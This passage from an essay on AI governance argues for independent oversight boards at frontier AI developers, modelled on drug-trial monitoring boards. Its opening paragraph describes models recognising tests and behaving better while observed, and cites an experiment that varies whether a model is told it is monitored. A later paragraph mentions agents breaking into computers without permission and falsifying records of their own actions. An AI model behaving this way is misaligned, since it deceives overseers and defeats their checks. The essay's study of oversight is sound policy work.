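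Unlike a patient's liver in a drug trial, a model may also recognise a test and behave better until it is over. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers tell a model in one stage that its developers are monitoring it and in another that they are not, then compare its results on a safety evaluation. A large gap is a bad sign, but a small one offers only limited reassurance, because the model may not believe what it is told. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of unobserved tasks but recognises 95 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The tests will show misbehaviour in only 0.1 per cent of tasks, one-twentieth of the true rate. The board should therefore give more weight to logs of the model's real work inside the company than to tests.

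The last difference is that AI developers, unlike drug companies, need to see results as they go to train their models, so their managers will often think they understand those results better than the board does. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that developers agree not to look at auditors' test questions or train models on them without permission. This would keep part of the evidence from the company, but it wouldn't make managers defer to the board. A penalty for ignoring the board's advice is therefore more necessary for an AI monitoring board than for a trial board.

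### Objections to borrowing from other industries

Developers can object that there are too few qualified outsiders. Schuett found few people with expertise in both AI and internal audit, and many of the best AI researchers already work for the companies that need oversight. A weak overseer could do harm, because other teams may check less carefully if they assume that the board will catch their mistakes. These problems are a good reason to start small, and five developers with five-member boards would need only 25 people. Much of the work, such as checking whether an executive overrode a safety rule, doesn't require an AI researcher. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests pairing a large accounting firm with a specialist in testing AI models.

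Trade secrets are a harder problem. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would have the model permanently. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. But reviewers rarely need to take anything away. They can work in a locked room on the company's computers, which record every file they open, and the company can divide the work so that no reviewer sees everything. Companies already show secrets to potential buyers under similar conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, which would discourage companies from using secrecy as an excuse. Some risk remains, but the reviewers may also find security holes that the company has missed.

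Oversight would also have to keep pace with releases. Gomez and colleagues report that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an auditor who visits once a year will miss most of them. A committee that meets twice a year, as at a nuclear plant, would do little better. How often a review is needed depends on how quickly its subject changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes yearly or half-yearly reviews of governance, extra reviews after major events such as a release, and automatic monitoring of how models behave. An auditor's approval would lapse when the model changed significantly. The paper's rough estimate is $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit and several million dollars a year for the most thorough kind, which a company that spends billions on computing can afford.

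Oversight would still delay some releases, and a developer may lose customers to a faster rival. Schuett replies that rushing a release can cost more than delaying it. After Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value.

Critics can also object that nobody has agreed how to measure danger. A trial board can count deaths, but a score on hacking tasks is only a rough guide to how much damage a model would do. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist. A bad threshold may also encourage developers to train models to score just below it, much as Gujarat's auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit. These are strong reasons not to rely on a single number, but weaker reasons not to have a board, which can consider several measures and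 use its judgement, as trial boards do. A board could also ask for a pause over warning signs that need little interpretation, such as an agent breaking into a computer it has no permission to use or falsifying the record of its own actions.

The remaining objection is that AI developers have no licence that a regulator could revoke. Unless a law prevents it, a developer can dismiss its overseer, let the contract expire or ignore the advice. Governments may also hesitate to punish a company they consider vital in the rivalry between the United States and China, just as the inspector general hesitates to exclude a maker of essential drugs.

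Compulsory membership of an industry standards body is one feature that would work at AI developers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees US stockbrokers. Stockbrokers take that authority seriously because the law generally requires those who deal with the public to belong to it. An AI version that developers could leave would have much less power over them.

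Before any new law passes, governments could apply some pressure by buying AI only from developers that pass an audit, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends. The Institute for Security and Technology favours making developers liable for severe harm, with no blanket exemption. Liability would give developers a reason to listen to an overseer even if they didn't need a licence, though a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay. Neither measure would let anyone stop a dangerous training run while it was under way, and only a new law could grant that power.
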